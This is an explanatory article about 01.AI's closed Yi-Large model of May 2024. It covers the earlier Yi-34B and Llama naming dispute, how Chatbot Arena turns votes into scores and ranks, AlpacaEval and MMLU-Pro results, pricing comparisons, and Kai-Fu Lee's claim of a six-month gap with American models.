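# Yi-Large: 01.AI's closed language model of May 2024 and its Chatbot Arena ranking

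## 01.AI and Chatbot Arena before May 2024

The Beijing start-up 01.AI released Yi-Large, a large language model, on 13 May 2024. The model was closed, meaning the company sold access but kept the trained parameters (the weights) to itself. A week later, Yi-Large ranked seventh on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard built from blind votes, according to a Chinese press report reposted by Wenxuecity (2024). The ranking drew attention partly because, as Tobin and Metz recalled in *China closing the AI gap with the rest of the world* (2024), social media users had ridiculed 01.AI six months earlier for building on American technology.

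### The company and its first model

Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, was born in Taiwan and worked at Apple, Microsoft and Google, where he was president of Google China, before going into venture capital. According to Verdict, he began putting the 01.AI team together in March 2023 and the company started operations in June. Journalists have used both as the founding date.

By early November 2023, 01.AI had more than 100 staff and a valuation above $1 billion, after a funding round led by Alibaba's cloud unit. *Kaifu Lee’s 01.AI Becomes Unicorn, Debuts ChatGPT-Like Model, Report Says* (Liao, 2023) states that the company had run up debts of tens of millions of dollars before that round, partly from training models. "We basically bet the farm," Lee said in an interview carried by The Edge Singapore.

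Before Yi-Large, 01.AI had released Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion parameters that works in English and Chinese. It was an open-weight model, so anyone could download the parameters and run them under the licence. The release log in 01.AI's *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs* dates the first weights to 2 November 2023 (the press reported them on 6 November) and puts the training text at 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The company also reported first place among open models on two public test rankings that month, one of them Chinese. Epoch AI's *Yi-34B* page ranks the model fifth of the 33 that the research group was tracking at the time of release. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, Yi-34B scored 76%, against 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023. On grade-school mathematics problems, Yi-34B scored 76% and GPT-4 scored 92%. Yi-34B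 was a very good open model from a company a few months old, but it was some way behind the best closed model.

### The dispute over Llama

The trouble began when a developer with the username ehartford posted on Yi-34B's page at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The developer wrote that Yi used exactly the architecture of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, except for two renamed tensors. A neural network's architecture specifies which operations it performs and in what order, and tensors are the arrays of numbers used in those operations. 01.AI had used the names "ln1" and "ln2" for the tensors called "input_layernorm" and "post_attention_layernorm" in Llama's code. Software written for Llama looks tensors up by name, so it did not work on Yi without changes. The developer praised the model and politely asked for the usual names.

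Other people in the thread saw the new names as concealment. One of them argued that if Yi needed Llama's code to run, it was either a derivative of Llama and bound by Meta's licence, or in breach of that licence. The Llama 2 licence covers code as well as weights, forbids using either to improve any other large language model, and requires companies with over 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The argument was weakened by a reply from someone involved in porting Llama to Hugging Face's software library, who said the library's version of the code did not fall under Meta's licence at all. Most people would have loaded Yi through that library.

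Richard Lin, 01.AI's open source director, agreed to restore the names and apologised. He wrote that the team had renamed parts of the code during its training experiments and "kinda dropped the ball" by not switching them back before release. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model* quoted a company statement denying any intention to hide the model's source. TechNode (2023) reported that the company stressed to Chinese outlets that the design followed the proven structure of GPT. Outsiders had no way to check the explanation about experiments, so the motive remains unconfirmed.

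01.AI's defence holds up well on the more important question of whether it had taken anything of value from Meta. The company conceded that Yi shared Llama's architecture but denied that it was a derivative, saying it had trained its own weights from scratch on its own data. Nobody in the Hugging Face thread produced evidence of copied weights. One participant who compared the code noted that Yi had a new tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) with a vocabulary twice as large as Llama's.

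The charge came back in February 2024, when the New York Times wrote that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology by "training its system with new data". EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models itself, published a rebuttal, arguing mainly that Llama 2's architecture contained little that Meta had invented. Google researchers had published Llama 2's activation function in 2020 and its more efficient form of attention in 2023, and its method for encoding the position of words came from a Chinese company, Zhuiyi Technology, in 2021. Models differ mostly in their training data, and Meta had disclosed almost nothing about Llama's. 01.AI therefore had to build its own dataset and training system, as any other developer would. EleutherAI relied on 01.AI's technical report for some of this, so its rebuttal is not fully independent, but its reasoning about architecture does not depend on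 the company's claims.

The part of the complaint that still holds is that 01.AI did not initially credit Llama. An entrepreneur in Hangzhou, speaking anonymously to the South China Morning Post, said that giving credit was good practice, like citing a research paper. 01.AI later added a note of thanks to Llama on its repository page.

### Why the next model was closed

Yi-34B brought 01.AI a reputation, but a model that anyone can download is hard to charge for. When 01.AI released the model, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the company already planned to sell proprietary models alongside its open ones and to build models of 100 to 400 billion parameters within 18 months. Lee said then that the proprietary model would use GPT-4 as its benchmark.

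Size may also have been a reason to keep Yi-Large closed. According to 01.AI's hardware guide, the chat version of Yi-34B runs on four high-end gaming graphics cards. A model several times larger needs data-centre equipment that few customers own, so most would have rented access even if the weights had been freely available.

Lee also told Fortune (2024) in March 2024 that too many model companies belonged to researchers "who care only about making a great model", and that he wanted this "science fair phase" to end. KrASIA described 01.AI's strategy as dual-track, with open and closed models for consumers and businesses in China and abroad. The company sold its strongest model, Yi-Large, as a closed product but continued to release open-weight models, including the Yi-1.5 series, which came out on the same day as Yi-Large.

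### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

A public ranking mattered to a company like 01.AI partly because customers cannot inspect a closed model and can easily doubt the seller's own test results. By 2024 Chatbot Arena was the ranking people in the field quoted most, and OpenAI and Google submitted their flagship models to it.

LMSYS, a research group with members at Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego, opened the Chatbot Arena site in spring 2023. After a week, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first leaderboard in *Chatbot Arena*, with nine models and 4,700 votes. They wanted to measure what fixed exams miss, since most requests to a chatbot have no single right answer that a program could check, and exam questions tend to leak into the text on which later models train.

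A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The names appear only after the vote. LMSYS discards votes cast after the names are known and filters out conversations that mention a model or its maker.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a later and fuller paper on the method, reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. English accounted for 77% of the conversations and Chinese for 5%. The site favours pairs of models for which another vote would reduce uncertainty most, and the ranking calculation reweights the votes to correct for this uneven sampling. To check the quality of the votes, the researchers asked Berkeley graduate students to judge a sample of the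 same contests blind, checking facts as they went. The crowd agreed with an individual expert in 73% to 83% of cases, slightly less often than two experts agreed with each other (79% to 90%).

Votes between pairs still have to become one list. LMSYS began with Elo, the rating system of competitive chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game:

**expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))**

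Here d is the model's score minus its opponent's. If one model had a score of 1250 and another 1200, d would be 50 for the stronger model. Since 10^(−50/400) is about 0.75, its expected win rate would be 1/1.75, or 57%. Even with a 50-point lead, then, users would be expected to prefer the weaker model's answer about four times out of ten. Equal scores give an expected win rate of 50%, a 100-point lead gives 64%, and a 200-point lead gives 76%.

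In the chess version, called online Elo, ratings change after every game. The winner gains K × (1 − expected win rate) points and the loser drops by the same amount, where K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. With K at 10, an upset win for the 1200 model would raise its rating by 5.7 points. Recent games count for more, which makes sense for people because they improve and decline. This is a drawback when rating a language model that does not change, because the same votes in a different order produce different ratings. LMSYS had been shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders to get a stable figure, but the resulting error margins were too wide.

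In December 2023 the group switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update of that month gives the reasons. LMSYS holds the complete record of votes and most models stay fixed, so there is no need to update game by game. Bradley-Terry assumes that each model has one constant strength, ξ, and that model A beats model B with probability

**1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))**

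A computer then finds the strengths that would make the actual votes most probable (a maximum-likelihood fit), counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. With only two models, the gap follows directly from the vote share, so a model that wins 57 of 100 votes is placed 49 points ahead. With dozens of models, no set of scores reproduces the results of every pairing exactly, and the fit is the best compromise across all of them. The curve is the same as Elo's in different units, and multiplying ξ by 400/ln 10, about 174, converts it to Elo points. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because only the differences matter.

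The assumption that a model's strength stays constant is least reliable for closed models, because a company can change a hosted model without telling anyone. LMSYS therefore tried to tie each entry to a dated version. When it separated two versions of GPT-4 that it had previously counted as one, their ratings differed by nearly 50 points.

Yi-34B's chat version was among the new entries in the same update. It scored 1102 on 3,123 votes, against 1217 for GPT-4-Turbo. By the formula, users would have preferred GPT-4-Turbo about 66% of the time. LMSYS named Yi-34B-Chat one of the two new leaders among open models.

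Closed models could also enter Chatbot Arena. Under the LMSYS (2024) policy in force at the end of May 2024, the public leaderboard listed a model only if third parties could use it and it had received enough votes for its rating to stabilize. A closed model met the first condition if it was available through a public API or service.

### From scores to ranks

A score from a few thousand votes is an estimate, so LMSYS publishes a 95% confidence interval around each score, the range in which the true score probably lies. According to the leaderboard page that LMSYS (2024) updated on 29 March, less than two months before Yi-Large's result, one model ranks above another only if the lower end of its interval is higher than the upper end of the other's. A model's rank is 1 plus the number of models that rank above it by this rule.

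| Model | Score | 95% interval | Place by score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1260 | 1255–1265 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1240 | 1234–1246 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1236 | 1232–1240 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 1230 | 1223–1237 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 1225 | 1221–1229 | 5 | 4 |

Only A is clearly better than B, C and D, so all three share second place. E overlaps with D but not with A, B or C, so it comes fourth.

If more people vote on B and its score stays at 1240, its interval might narrow to 1238–1242. The lower end is now above D's upper end of 1237, so D falls to third even though its own score and interval have not changed. A strong new model at the top can push a model down in the same way.

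The rule also gives each model the best rank that the intervals allow. Chiang and colleagues explained that this method is unlikely to rank a model too low, but that a guarantee against ranking one too high would require the opposite comparison. In their analysis of some 213,000 votes, Yi-34B-Chat could have ranked anywhere from 6th to 19th.

The leaderboard, since renamed Arena, no longer uses shared ranks. It now ranks each model by score and shows its best and worst possible ranks alongside. Given the intervals in the table, Model D would appear fourth, with possible ranks from 2 to 5.

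## The launch of 13 May 2024: claimed results, price and sale abroad

01.AI launched Yi-Large for businesses and software developers, who would pay by the token. At the same event, it launched Wanzhi, a free assistant for Chinese consumers that makes documents, spreadsheets and slides. 01.AI claimed that Yi-Large beat GPT-4 and cost less than a third as much as GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's top model that morning. Both claims had some merit, but OpenAI released GPT-4o the same day at half the price of GPT-4 Turbo.

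### A model of about 100 billion parameters

01.AI called Yi-Large a "千亿" parameter model in Chinese, according to the briefing transcript on Wenxuecity. The term combines 千 (thousand) and 亿 (100 million) to mean 100 billion, or loosely anything of that order. English-language outlets reported the figure incorrectly. KrASIA gave a trillion parameters, as did the headline of Pandaily's *01.AI Releases A Trillion Parameter Closed-Source Large Model ‘Yi-Large’*. That article's first sentence has "billion-parameter", as does CGTN's *AI expert Kai-Fu Lee's new large model surpasses GPT-4* (2024). Cheng (2024), in *AI expert's large model beats OpenAI's GPT-4*, came closest with "over 100 billion", although the article wrongly counts the parameters in tokens. The confusion may have arisen because the Chinese for a trillion, 万亿, differs by only one character, and because 01.AI announced a trillion-parameter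 successor at the same event.

01.AI does not seem to have published an exact parameter count for Yi-Large. Fireworks AI (2024), which hosts models for developers, lists it at 70 billion parameters. A host should know the size of a model it runs, but the same page wrongly describes Yi-Large as an open model, so the figure may also be a mistake.

According to NVIDIA's *Yi-Large Model Card*, Yi-Large is a dense model, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. It has the standard components that figured in the Llama dispute. It handles only text and can take in at most 32,000 tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. 01.AI trained it from scratch on text in several languages, including English, Chinese, Spanish and Japanese. Lee told Bloomberg that the company had trained its models on Nvidia H100 chips "legally brought into China". Rai (2024) reported in *China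 is still waiting for its ‘ChatGPT moment’* that some of the H100s came from Alibaba.

The most detailed part of NVIDIA's card describes how 01.AI saved computation. Developers commonly train in a format that stores each number in 16 bits. An 8-bit format is faster but less precise, and the errors can spoil a long training run. 01.AI had no finished 16-bit run to compare against, so at intervals it trained in both formats, compared the prediction error and test results, and used the 16-bit version to correct the 8-bit one where necessary. According to the card, the method made training 1.3 times as fast. This part of the card also mentions "a trillion-parameter model", which could be the planned successor or a repeat of the translation error.

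01.AI left out the amount of training text, the computing power and the cost. NVIDIA's card links to a technical report, *Yi* (2024), which dates from March and covers models of 6 and 34 billion parameters. 01.AI appears never to have published a technical report or a safety evaluation for Yi-Large itself. The terms of use on NVIDIA's card mention safety only to disclaim any promise that the models are secure or free from errors.

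Yi-Large's successor was Yi-XLarge, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network and so needs less computation than a dense model of the same size. According to KrASIA, it was still early in training but already scored higher than Yi-Large on four tests, including MMLU and the programming test HumanEval. The project was slightly at odds with Lee's interview that day, in which he compared giant models to a spaceship that cannot get you from Sacramento to San Francisco. 01.AI does not appear to have released a model called Yi-XLarge.

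### Ahead of GPT-4, but which GPT-4?

According to Cheng, Lee said Yi-Large had overtaken GPT-4 in reasoning and five other areas. KrASIA wrote of six datasets but named only two, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AlignBench (Chinese prompts, with answers graded by a language model). It also described both as part of SuperCLUE, a separate Chinese ranking, which is probably a translation error. CGTN's list of areas included code generation, mathematical reasoning and following instructions. None of these articles gives scores for the six tests or mentions an outside tester, so the results are probably the company's own.

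The articles also don't specify which version of GPT-4 Yi-Large had beaten. By then the name covered the original model of March 2023 and several updates, the latest being GPT-4 Turbo of 9 April 2024. KrASIA compared the unfinished Yi-XLarge with the April version, which suggests that Yi-Large had beaten an older one.

### Second place on AlpacaEval

Outsiders could look up one claim, Yi-Large's ranking on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test from Stanford. Yi-Large answered a fixed set of instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo judged each answer against its own earlier answer to the same instruction. A win rate of 50% means the judge has no overall preference.

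GPT-4 Turbo tends to prefer longer answers, so a model can gain by being wordy. The length-controlled win rate corrects for this. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the method fits a curve to the judge's decisions using the instruction, the model and the difference in length. In simplified form:

**chance that the judge prefers the model = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + c + bL))**

Here q is the model's quality relative to GPT-4 Turbo, c adjusts for the instruction, L is how much longer the model's answer is, and b is the strength of the judge's bias towards longer answers. Setting L to zero in the fitted formula and averaging over all the instructions gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

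Pandaily reported that at launch Yi-Large ranked second to GPT-4 Turbo by length-controlled win rate and first in the world by uncorrected win rate. By 14 May, according to CGTN, the addition of GPT-4o had moved Yi-Large down to third on the length-controlled measure. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the leaderboard of 22 May, which lists length-controlled rates of 57.5% for GPT-4o, 55.0% for GPT-4 Turbo and 51.9% for Yi-Large. Yi-Large's uncorrected rate was 57.5%, so the correction cut its lead over the 50% mark from 7.5 points to 1.9. By this method, about three-quarters of the lead came from longer answers.

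Storm-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, was close behind with a published rate of 50.5%. A model less than a tenth of Yi-Large's size was probably not as capable in general. Its result more likely shows that a developer can tune a small model to give the kind of answer that GPT-4 Turbo rates highly.

AlpacaEval is still useful as a cheap first check. According to *RainbowPO*, the length correction raised the agreement between its ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. That figure covers the whole list, and a single model's positions in the two rankings can still differ widely. In 01.AI's *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, for example, Yi-34B-Chat ranked second only to GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval data up to January 2024, but its Chatbot Arena score a month earlier was 115 points lower than GPT-4 Turbo's.

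A judge's bias towards its own style is harder to remove than a bias towards length. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) repeats the Stanford team's warning that the corrected score may still favour models fine-tuned on GPT-4's outputs. Nothing public shows whether 01.AI used such outputs for Yi-Large.

CGTN overstated Stanford's role by calling the ranking "certified" by Stanford. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), the paper that describes the corrected score, says outside contributors supplied more than 100 of the models on the list. AlpacaEval's log shows that Yi-Large Preview was also submitted as a proposed change to the project's public files.

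*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (October 2024) showed that a "null model", which returned the same text to every instruction, could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on the test, well above anything on the May leaderboard. This is not evidence that 01.AI cheated, and a constant reply would be obvious to anyone who read it. But the researchers pointed out that a cheat could use a language model to write less noticeable versions.

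Lee said, when asked a week after the launch, that Chatbot Arena was more credible than AlpacaEval, even though Yi-Large ranked higher on AlpacaEval. Huang Wenhao, who led model training at 01.AI, added that GPT-4, which grades the answers on AlpacaEval, has its own biases.

### Results from outside testers

In June 2024 Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) published *MMLU-Pro*, a harder version of the MMLU exam with about 12,000 questions and up to ten answer options each. They gave most models five worked examples per subject and asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Yi-Large got 58.1% right. That was behind GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (69.0%), Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (68.5%) and GPT-4 Turbo, and only slightly ahead of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B (56.2%). The results by subject are more interesting:

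| Subject | Yi-Large | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 58.1% | 63.7% | 72.6% | 43.0% |
| Mathematics | 64.8% | 62.8% | 76.1% | 31.8% |
| Engineering | 45.4% | 35.9% | 55.0% | 32.6% |
| Physics | 57.0% | 61.0% | 74.7% | 35.0% |
| History | 49.6% | 67.7% | 70.1% | 52.0% |
| Law | 36.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% | 32.7% |
| Psychology | 50.6% | 78.3% | 79.2% | 62.5% |

Yi-Large beat GPT-4 Turbo in mathematics and engineering, which gives some support to the launch claim about mathematical reasoning. It was far behind in history, law and psychology. The psychology score is strange, because 01.AI's much smaller Yi-34B scored 12 points higher. The scoring method may partly explain this. When the program could not find an answer in the expected format, it picked an option at random, so a model that often strayed from the format would get a score that understated its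 knowledge. Wang and colleagues do not report how often this happened with Yi-Large.

Yi-Large was also tested on Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the March 2023 GPT-4. In Stanford AIMS Lab's results in *Arena-Hard-Auto*, Yi-Large-preview averaged 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.67 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for Claude 3 Opus. If 0.5 means a tie, as the scale implies, Yi-Large did beat the original GPT-4 but not the version on sale in May 2024. Like AlpacaEval, the test can reward answers that please the judge rather than better answers, and the null model also did very well on it. That may be why Yi-Large beat Claude 3 Opus on this test but scored ten points lower on MMLU-Pro, which has fixed answers.

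The same results include a separate entry for "yi-large", without "preview", at 0.58. Huang had told reporters in May that the model on Chatbot Arena was identical to the one in 01.AI's API. Both can be true if 01.AI changed the model later, but a customer who bought Yi-Large because of the preview's results may have received a slightly weaker model.

### The price, worked through

Yi-Large was the most capable of six models on 01.AI's new API. Yi-Large-Turbo balanced quality and speed at a lower price. Yi-Medium was for everyday chat and translation, and its variant Yi-Medium-200K accepted very long documents. The other two were Yi-Vision, which could interpret images, and Yi-Spark, a light and fast model for simple tasks.

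Yi-Large's API used the same request format as OpenAI's, as 01.AI's earlier service for the Yi-34B models had done. A developer with a program running on GPT-4 could switch to Yi-Large by changing little more than the web address, access key and model name, and could switch away just as easily.

Lan Yuchuan of 01.AI said the price was RMB 20 per million tokens, less than a third of GPT-4 Turbo's, according to KrASIA. Lee gave Bloomberg a different price on the same day: $2.50 per million tokens of input (the text a customer sends) and $12 per million tokens of output (the text the model writes). The price abroad eventually became a flat $3 per million tokens, as listed in *Yi-Large*, a page by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of hosted models.

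Suppose a company sends three million tokens and gets one million back. At OpenAI's prices of May 2024, and at KrASIA's exchange rate of about 7.25 yuan to the dollar, the bill would be:

| Model and price | Input, per million | Output, per million | Total | Share of GPT-4 Turbo bill | Share of GPT-4o bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | $10 | $30 | $60 | 100% | 200% |
| GPT-4o | $5 | $15 | $30 | 50% | 100% |
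| Yi-Large in China | $2.76 | $2.76 | $11.04 | 18% | 37% |
| Yi-Large abroad | $3 | $3 | $12 | 20% | 40% |
| Yi-Large, as quoted by Lee | $2.50 | $12 | $19.50 | 32.5% | 65% |

Against GPT-4 Turbo, "less than one-third" was true and even modest at the flat price. It held for any mix of input and output, since $3 is under a third of $10. At the price Lee quoted, the claim only just held for this job, and would have failed for one with more output. Against GPT-4o it failed in all three cases. At $3, Yi-Large would have cost under a third of GPT-4o only if output made up more than 40% of the tokens, which is unusual for work such as summarising documents. (The comparison also assumes that both companies' tokenizers cut a text into the same number of tokens, which is only roughly right.)

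Artificial Analysis rated Yi-Large below average in quality and above average in price among the models it compared in 2024.

### The price war at home

Yi-Large looked expensive in China within days of its launch. On 15 May ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set the input price of its main Doubao model at RMB 0.8 per million tokens, one twenty-fifth of Yi-Large's price. On 21 May Alibaba cut the input price of one of its Qwen models to RMB 0.5 per million tokens, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free.

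When reporters asked whether 01.AI would also cut its prices, Lee said he had no price change to announce. He expected the cost of running models to fall about tenfold a year across the industry, which he thought was good for everyone, but he would not match companies that sold at a loss. He compared such pricing to that of ofo, a bike-sharing company that used up its investors' money. He said Tesla does not cut its prices when another brand sells cheaper cars, and "we are Tesla". He also asked whether it made much difference to a customer if a million tokens cost a few yuan or more than ten.

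The price difference probably matters little to a customer with a hard task and few requests, but it determines which models a company can afford for a busy chatbot that uses billions of tokens a month. A billion tokens a month cost RMB 20,000 with Yi-Large and RMB 800 at ByteDance's input price. Lee's answer therefore depended on Yi-Large being clearly better than its Chinese rivals, and he invited any rival that disagreed to prove its case on Chatbot Arena.

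In late June, OpenAI warned developers in China that from 9 July it would block API traffic from places it did not support. Alibaba and nearly ten other Chinese companies tried to win the affected customers, according to Dou (2024), in *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*. 01.AI announced its "Yi API Half-Price Replacement Plan" on the evening of 25 June. New customers got RMB 100 of credit, a 50% bonus on any money they paid in, and help adapting their prompts, according to Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China*.

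At the launch price, RMB 100 bought five million tokens of Yi-Large. The bonus turned every RMB 100 into RMB 150 of credit, a discount of one third. Zhipu, another Beijing start-up, was more generous, giving away 50 million tokens of its GLM-4 model and 100 million of a lighter one. There may also have been fewer OpenAI customers to win over than it seemed, since Pandaily noted that many Chinese companies ran their OpenAI-based services from overseas sites and that the same models were still legally available through Microsoft's cloud.

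### Selling abroad

Lee had said in May that 01.AI would turn to foreign markets if Chinese competitors preferred to lose everything rather than let anyone else win. The company's first business customers were already abroad, and he thought foreign customers were much more willing to pay. In China, he said, a supplier might get a few hundred thousand yuan for a trial project and a few million for a contract, and lose money on each one. He had seen too much of that as an investor in an earlier generation of AI companies.

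01.AI offered the model directly on its international site, *Build now with Yi-Large*, along with Yi-Large-Turbo, Yi-Vision and Yi-Large-FC, a version that could operate other software. In a notice there, 01.AI said the API would be "temporarily unavailable" from 25 August because of "business adjustments", and directed customers to register on the Chinese platform instead. The notice has no year, but the page has a 2024 copyright line. 01.AI therefore probably closed this API little more than three months after the launch, even though it had just described foreign customers as the better business.

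The site also named NVIDIA, Fireworks and Alibaba Cloud as places to get the model. NVIDIA's catalogue let developers try Yi-Large for free, but the model card prohibited production use and 01.AI's terms there limited it to non-profit research, so companies that wanted to build a product on it needed a commercial host. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other hosts, listed the model on 25 June 2024, according to its page *Yi Large* (2024). Fireworks added it a day later.

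Yi-Large has since become less available through these services. OpenRouter has had no provider for it since 23 October 2025. Fireworks lists the model but does not sell it by the token, so customers must rent dedicated graphics processors to run it. NVIDIA's *yi-large* catalogue page, which has a 2025 copyright line, offers a free API for development and marks the model as a preview.

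## The Arena ranking of 20 May 2024 and the claim of a six-month gap

On 20 May 2024, a week after the launch, LMSYS updated the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and Yi-Large ranked seventh, the highest of any Chinese model. *How LMSYS Chatbot Arena Ranks Yi‑Large Among Global LLMs*, from the Chinese newsletter NewBeeNLP, put its score at about 1240, against 1287 for GPT-4o in first place. It gives the same rounded score for GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, so Yi-Large was in a tight group some way behind GPT-4o.

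### Results by language and type of prompt

LMSYS also ranks models on subsets of the votes, and Yi-Large shared first place with GPT-4o on Chinese prompts. This result may have helped its overall rank a little, because the overall list pools all languages. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the leaderboard, reports that Chinese prompts rose from 5–7% of the total in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when a separate Chinese ranking opened, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025.

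Yi-Large also tied for second place with versions of GPT-4 in coding, longer queries and hard prompts. The hard-prompts category was new that day. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes how Llama 3 70B was used to check more than a million prompts against seven criteria, such as domain knowledge, problem-solving and technical accuracy. The category consists of the prompts that met at least six, about 20% of the total. A request for a hydroponic nutrient solution for lettuce, with precise amounts, meets six, while "Hello" meets none. Llama only sorts the prompts, and users' votes still decide which model wins.

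Huang Wenhao, 01.AI's head of model training, told reporters that Yi-Large ranked higher on hard prompts because of its intelligence. That may be right, but the hard-prompt ranking also used a smaller sample. A confidence interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so if Yi-Large's score was accurate to within 5 points on the full list, it was accurate to within about 11 points on hard prompts. *Chatbot Arena Categories*, by Li, Chiang and colleagues, puts prompts of over 500 tokens at about 10% of the total, which would make the figure for longer queries about 16 points. Wider intervals lead to more shared ranks, so with scores this close, some ties for second were likely even if Yi-Large was no better on hard prompts.

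LMSYS also announced that it would thin out repeated prompts. Many first-time visitors type a greeting, and the answers give them little reason to prefer one model. LMSYS kept only 25 occurrences of each of the 1,000 or so most common prompts, which removed about 8.6% of all votes. NewBeeNLP reports that this raised Yi-Large's score and moved it up to joint fourth, with Claude 3 Opus and the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The newsletter appears to be the only source for that rank.

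The press report on Wenxuecity says the ranking drew on more than 11.7 million votes, which is almost certainly ten times too many. Chiang and colleagues gave a total of just over 1.5 million when they presented Chatbot Arena at a conference that July, and a year after Yi-Large's result, Singh and colleagues put it at about 3 million. The true figure in May was probably 1.17 million, which is 117万 in Chinese, but the report has 1170万.

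### The scores on 10 June

Three weeks later, on the leaderboard of 10 June, Yi-Large was ninth with 1239 points, listed as Yi-Large-preview. The table shows four other models from that list and how often users would be expected to prefer Yi-Large's answer to theirs.

| Model | Released | Score | Yi-Large-preview's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1287 | 43% |
| GPT-4-1106-preview (the first GPT-4 Turbo) | November 2023 | 1251 | 48% |
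| Yi-Large-preview | May 2024 | 1239 | – |
| Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | June 2024 | 1187 | 57% |
| GPT-4-0314 (the first GPT-4) | March 2023 | 1186 | 58% |

GPT-4o's 48-point lead means it would win about 57% of its contests with Yi-Large. Yi-Large's score was almost exactly halfway between those of the first GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Yi-Large's score had hardly changed since May, so the most likely reason for the drop is that two stronger models had joined the list. Google had two new Gemini versions dated 14 May. In August, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) ranked both above GPT-4-1106-preview, which was ahead of Yi-Large in June. If both entered between 20 May and 10 June, as their dates suggest, they account for the whole drop.

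### Lee's argument for six months

On 21 May, Lee told a small group of reporters in an online briefing that the gap between Chinese models and OpenAI's flagship had shrunk from 7–10 years to six months. According to the transcript on Wenxuecity, he reasoned that nearly every model ranked above Yi-Large had come out in 2024, and that Yi-Large could beat anything released before November 2023. He concluded that it was about as good as the best American models of six months earlier.

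The release dates support him. The oldest American model still ahead of Yi-Large in June was GPT-4-1106-preview, which OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, six months and a week before Yi-Large. Six months is strictly a minimum, because Yi-Large had not caught up with that model, but it was only 12 points behind, a difference few users would notice.

The delay looks much longer when measured from the release of the first GPT-4 to the date a Chinese model passed it. OpenAI released that model in March 2023, and Yi-Large clearly beat it 14 months later, in May 2024. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B was only level with the first GPT-4 in June. Another Chinese model may have passed it before Yi-Large did, but probably not by much.

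The two answers differ because OpenAI's progress was uneven. By the June scores, its best model stayed at 1186 for almost eight months, then jumped 65 points in November 2023. Lee's method gives "six months" for any Chinese model that scores between the first GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and Yi-Large was about four-fifths of the way up that range. If OpenAI had improved steadily between the two releases, it would have reached Yi-Large's score of 1239 in late September 2023. The delay would then be nearly eight months, so six months was a slightly generous estimate, though the result behind it was real.

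The gap in points had also narrowed. Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, which uses figures from Stanford's AI Index, puts the lead of the best American model over the best Chinese one at 103 points in January 2024. By June, Yi-Large had cut it to 48. At those leads, users would have preferred the American model about 64% of the time in January and 57% in June.

The "7–10 years" part of the claim is much weaker. Lee explained it as how much earlier OpenAI and Google had started large-model research than 01.AI. The six months is a difference in results, so it makes no sense to say that one shrank to the other. When a reporter asked Huang how Chinese models had caught up so quickly, he began by saying that he did not think they had ever been 7–10 years behind.

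Lee also argued that his team had done more with fewer people and less computing power. He said Google had 2,000 people working on its models and OpenAI 1,000, while 01.AI had fewer than 100, including those who built its computing systems. He put 01.AI's training compute and model size at less than a tenth of theirs, and later in the briefing gave 5% for compute. Neither rival had published these figures for its latest models, so the ratios are Lee's estimates. The lack of published sizes also makes it hard to verify his claim that Yi-Large was the best in the world among models of around 100 billion parameters. Llama 3 70B, a rival of known size, scored about 1200, which implies that users would have preferred Yi-Large's answer roughly 56% of the time.

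He was more careful about China, saying he could not be sure that Yi-Large was the best Chinese model because only three had taken part. The press report names five, from three companies. A stronger Chinese model outside the ranking would have weakened Yi-Large's claim to be first in China, but it would also have narrowed the gap with America. In a later interview, translated in Geopolitechs' *Kai-Fu Lee‘s latest remarks on LLM and China's AI industry*, Lee ranked companies instead of models, which put 01.AI fourth, behind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

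### Whether a company can train for live prompts

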